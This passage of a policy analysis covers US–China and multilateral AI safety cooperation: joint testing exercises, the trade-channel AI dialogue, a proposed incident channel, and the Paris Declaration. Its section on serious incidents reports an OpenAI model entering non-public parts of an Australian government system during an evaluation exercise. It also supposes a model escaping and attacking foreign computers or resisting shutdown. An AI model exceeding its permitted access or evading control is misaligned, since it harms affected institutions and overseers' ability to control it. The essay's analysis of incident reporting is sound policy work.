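| Tests with Britain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before release | Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after release |

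The new administration more plausibly explains why American testers were missing from the third exercise than from the second. The first results of the second exercise came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. The institutes had over 6,000 prompts to translate, so they had probably divided up the work while Joe Biden was still president. The third exercise came out in July, after Lutnick's instructions. The American institute's change of name is weak evidence of a political cause in either case, because Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name and still helped lead both exercises.

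The institute could justify the work that continued as serving American interests. In February 2026, NIST promised that the institute would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Other countries' testers now follow methods drafted in the United States, which gives the United States influence. A joint report on a Chinese model's hacking ability is useful to a government that worries about Chinese models. Marking answers in a test that Singapore designed would have brought fewer such benefits.

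Politics therefore seems to have determined which topics technical work covered, without stopping the work altogether. But an institute with $10 million a year has to turn down some work whoever is president, so one country's record isn't enough to tell whether a topic was left out because of policy or a limited budget.

### Which topics could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the risk of joint AI safety research helping the other side depends on the topic. They consider whether the research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

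A verification mechanism lets one party check that another is keeping a promise. Suppose two governments agree that no company will train a model above a certain size without outside testing. Each wants proof that the other's data centres comply, but neither will let foreign inspectors copy a model. Researchers from both countries could still work together on projects that don't require anyone to hand over a model. They could work openly on a device that reveals only how much computing a data centre has done, or on a shared protocol, which is a common procedure such as a rule on which settings testers must record.

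By the same criteria, a joint test of whether an unreleased model can help make a weapon looks much worse. The testers would have to improve the model's performance on dangerous tasks, both sides would see the results, and a dishonest partner could keep the methods.

The argument fits events fairly well for protocols. American and Chinese experts both work in SC 42, and Chinese testers don't need anyone's permission to read the Network's guidance on keeping logs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on the AI talks, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

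Verification has fared worse. It is missing from the topics Bessent listed and from the published Chinese account of what November's talks might cover. One reason may be that the two countries have no limits on AI to verify. The seismologists, though, had a basic design for their monitoring system 18 years before governments adopted the test ban treaty.

The governments instead began with a channel for reporting incidents, which is a harder case under the three criteria because a useful warning tells a rival that a developer has lost control of a model and may reveal what the model can do. But a promise to send warnings is easy to make while nobody has defined which incidents count. The analysis is therefore more useful for identifying what rivals could do safely than for predicting what they will choose.

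Even a topic that is safe in all three respects can cause conflict. NIST has described American work in the Network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. If both governments see writing protocols as a contest for influence, each may object to a harmless text because the other wrote it.

### Talks through the trade channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry, planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in supporting roles. China seems to have treated the talks largely as a way to stabilize relations, while the Americans came to discuss risks and technology.

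The subject came up again two years later, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. This time the governments gave it to their trade negotiators because, according to an analysis from Fudan University, the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable working relationship.

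In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they discussed both trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the eighth round of trade consultations.

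The main commitments came during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, when the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published versions, which differ slightly. The White House described a dialogue on super intelligence and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government described a dialogue on AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

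The trade channel has a regular timetable and is led by senior people who can speak for their presidents, which the AI institutes' staff can't do. But it also exposes the AI talks to every quarrel over tariffs and chips. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too.

A second weakness is that trade negotiators don't test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

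### No sign of a November round

The Chinese side had a fairly concrete list for the November talks. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very short in September. The post names three possible topics: a common way to classify and grade risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. On incidents, the two sides would need to settle which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't report.

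The date of the meeting was less clear. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻). On 10 November, the day Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the matter "a work in progress" and said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

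Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, for about an hour. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more definite account from Bessent, who said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

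The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. That sentence does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November.

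As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place. Officials may have met privately, and the White House could treat the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange. But no public record shows that the two sides discussed the items on the Chinese list, so the round should count as undelivered for now. The leaders' next chance to discuss it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

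General hostility doesn't explain the gap well. On 16 November the American government tightened restrictions on AI chips for China, and the leaders met anyway three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that a new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November, by video, to discuss tariffs. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, says farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls. The obstacle may be a disagreement about AI in particular, or the governments may not yet know what a technical agreement on it should contain.

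### What would count as a serious incident?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. Nothing announced at the summit provided that information.

An incident described in the same article shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. One could argue that Washington should have warned Beijing, because a leading developer's model had got into a foreign government's system, or that no warning was needed, because the model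 touched nothing Chinese and did little known harm. Without a definition of a serious incident, each government can decide for itself, and one that expects embarrassment will usually decide that an incident wasn't serious. Australia, the country affected, would have no place in the channel.

The channel would be most valuable if an escaped model attacked computers in the other country. In the first hours, the victims couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of this kind of misreading and notes that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice. Ordinary reporting deadlines, such as the two days the EU's code of practice allows for the most urgent cases, would be too long.

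A workable rule could be short. In a hypothetical version, each government would warn the other within six hours of learning that a model developed in its country had acted without permission on systems in the other country, or that a developer had failed to shut a model down. The first message would give the time, the kind of system affected and whether the model was still running, but not the model's methods. Each government would name an office staffed day and night, and the two offices would exchange a practice message every month.

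Such a rule needs little trust, and the practice messages would at least show whether anyone answers. The rule would still depend on honesty, because the receiving government couldn't easily check whether an attack was really an accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he thinks distrust could hold back even those.

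Private experts have more freedom than officials to continue technical work when governments disagree. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues in which American and Chinese specialists from universities and think tanks discuss AI risks. These specialists could draft a list of reportable incidents without waiting for either president, but only governments can staff the channel for reporting them.

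### Two declarations without Washington or Beijing

Other governments have not waited for the two largest AI powers. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. They asked for three things:

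1. AI companies should have their models tested before release, as a requirement, and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed thresholds.

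The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories can't require testing where most of the leading developers are based, although the EU can set conditions for selling models in its own market. Six days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), so its absence doesn't mean that it rejects international rules.

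Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text on 9 November, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the large Chinese developers did not sign.

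The Paris text is weaker on testing, which may have made it easier for companies and the three additional powers to accept. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could keep that promise without changing anything. The signatories commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports.

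The signatories went further on publishing results. They agreed to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols. The standardised format addresses a weakness in the Network's work, since the institutes listed common report templates among their open questions in February. The signatories also recognise that the Network can help make results comparable, but they gave it no money or formal task, and only four of its ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed.

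American companies' signatures can't fully make up for their government's absence. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish their own results, but the White House's request in September concerned both companies. If Washington asked them to withhold findings about a new model, they could comply without breaching the declaration by describing the findings as sensitive.

### From pledge to usable output

Nobody can use these commitments yet, because they are still only promises, such as to write a format or open a channel. The governments set no date for the channel or the repository, so nobody can judge whether either is late. The table gives the smallest step that would let an outsider use or check each pledge.

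| Pledge | What the published terms leave open | A first usable version |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Staff, threshold, deadline and response | A two-page procedure and a log of practice messages |
| US–China exchange of testing practices, expected by Washington | Whether China agrees, and which practices | One protocol that each country runs on the same open-weight model, with both scores published |
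| Common standards and shared incident reports (September call) | Who drafts them and by when | One incident form that regulators in several countries accept |
| Standardised publication (Paris) | The format, and who decides what is sensitive | A template, filled in for one named model |
| Shared repository (Paris) | Host, budget and opening date | A public site with that report, its code and its logs |

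The Paris signatories could start with little new work. The records already recommended in the Network's guidance would be a reasonable first half of a reporting template. The second half would cover the number of tasks and attempts, the score with its uncertainty, how the judge model compared with human markers, and what the testers left out. Hugging Face already runs a platform for sharing models, and Mistral AI releases open-weight ones. The four signatories with institutes in the Network could run one public benchmark on a Mistral model and each post a complete report.

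That would repeat the 2024 pilot with public records, so an outsider could trace a gap between two scores without asking for anyone's logs. A regulator could not use it to tell whether an unreleased model is dangerous. The signatories would find their promise harder to keep when an unwelcome finding first emerged about one of their own products. If the company can decide alone that the finding is sensitive, the repository may end up containing mostly tests that models passed. A better rule would require each signatory to list every evaluation it has completed, with its subject and date, and to give a reason whenever it withholds a result.

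The US–China protocol could be just as modest. Both countries' testers can already download the same open-weight model, so neither would need access to the other's laboratories, and a public benchmark in English and Chinese would reveal no secret questions. The two scores might well differ at first, as they did between Singapore and its American and British partners. The exercise would be useful because it would show whether the testers could then exchange logs and agree on the cause. If they can't do this for a public model and a harmless test, they are unlikely to agree in a crisis on why a model has escaped.
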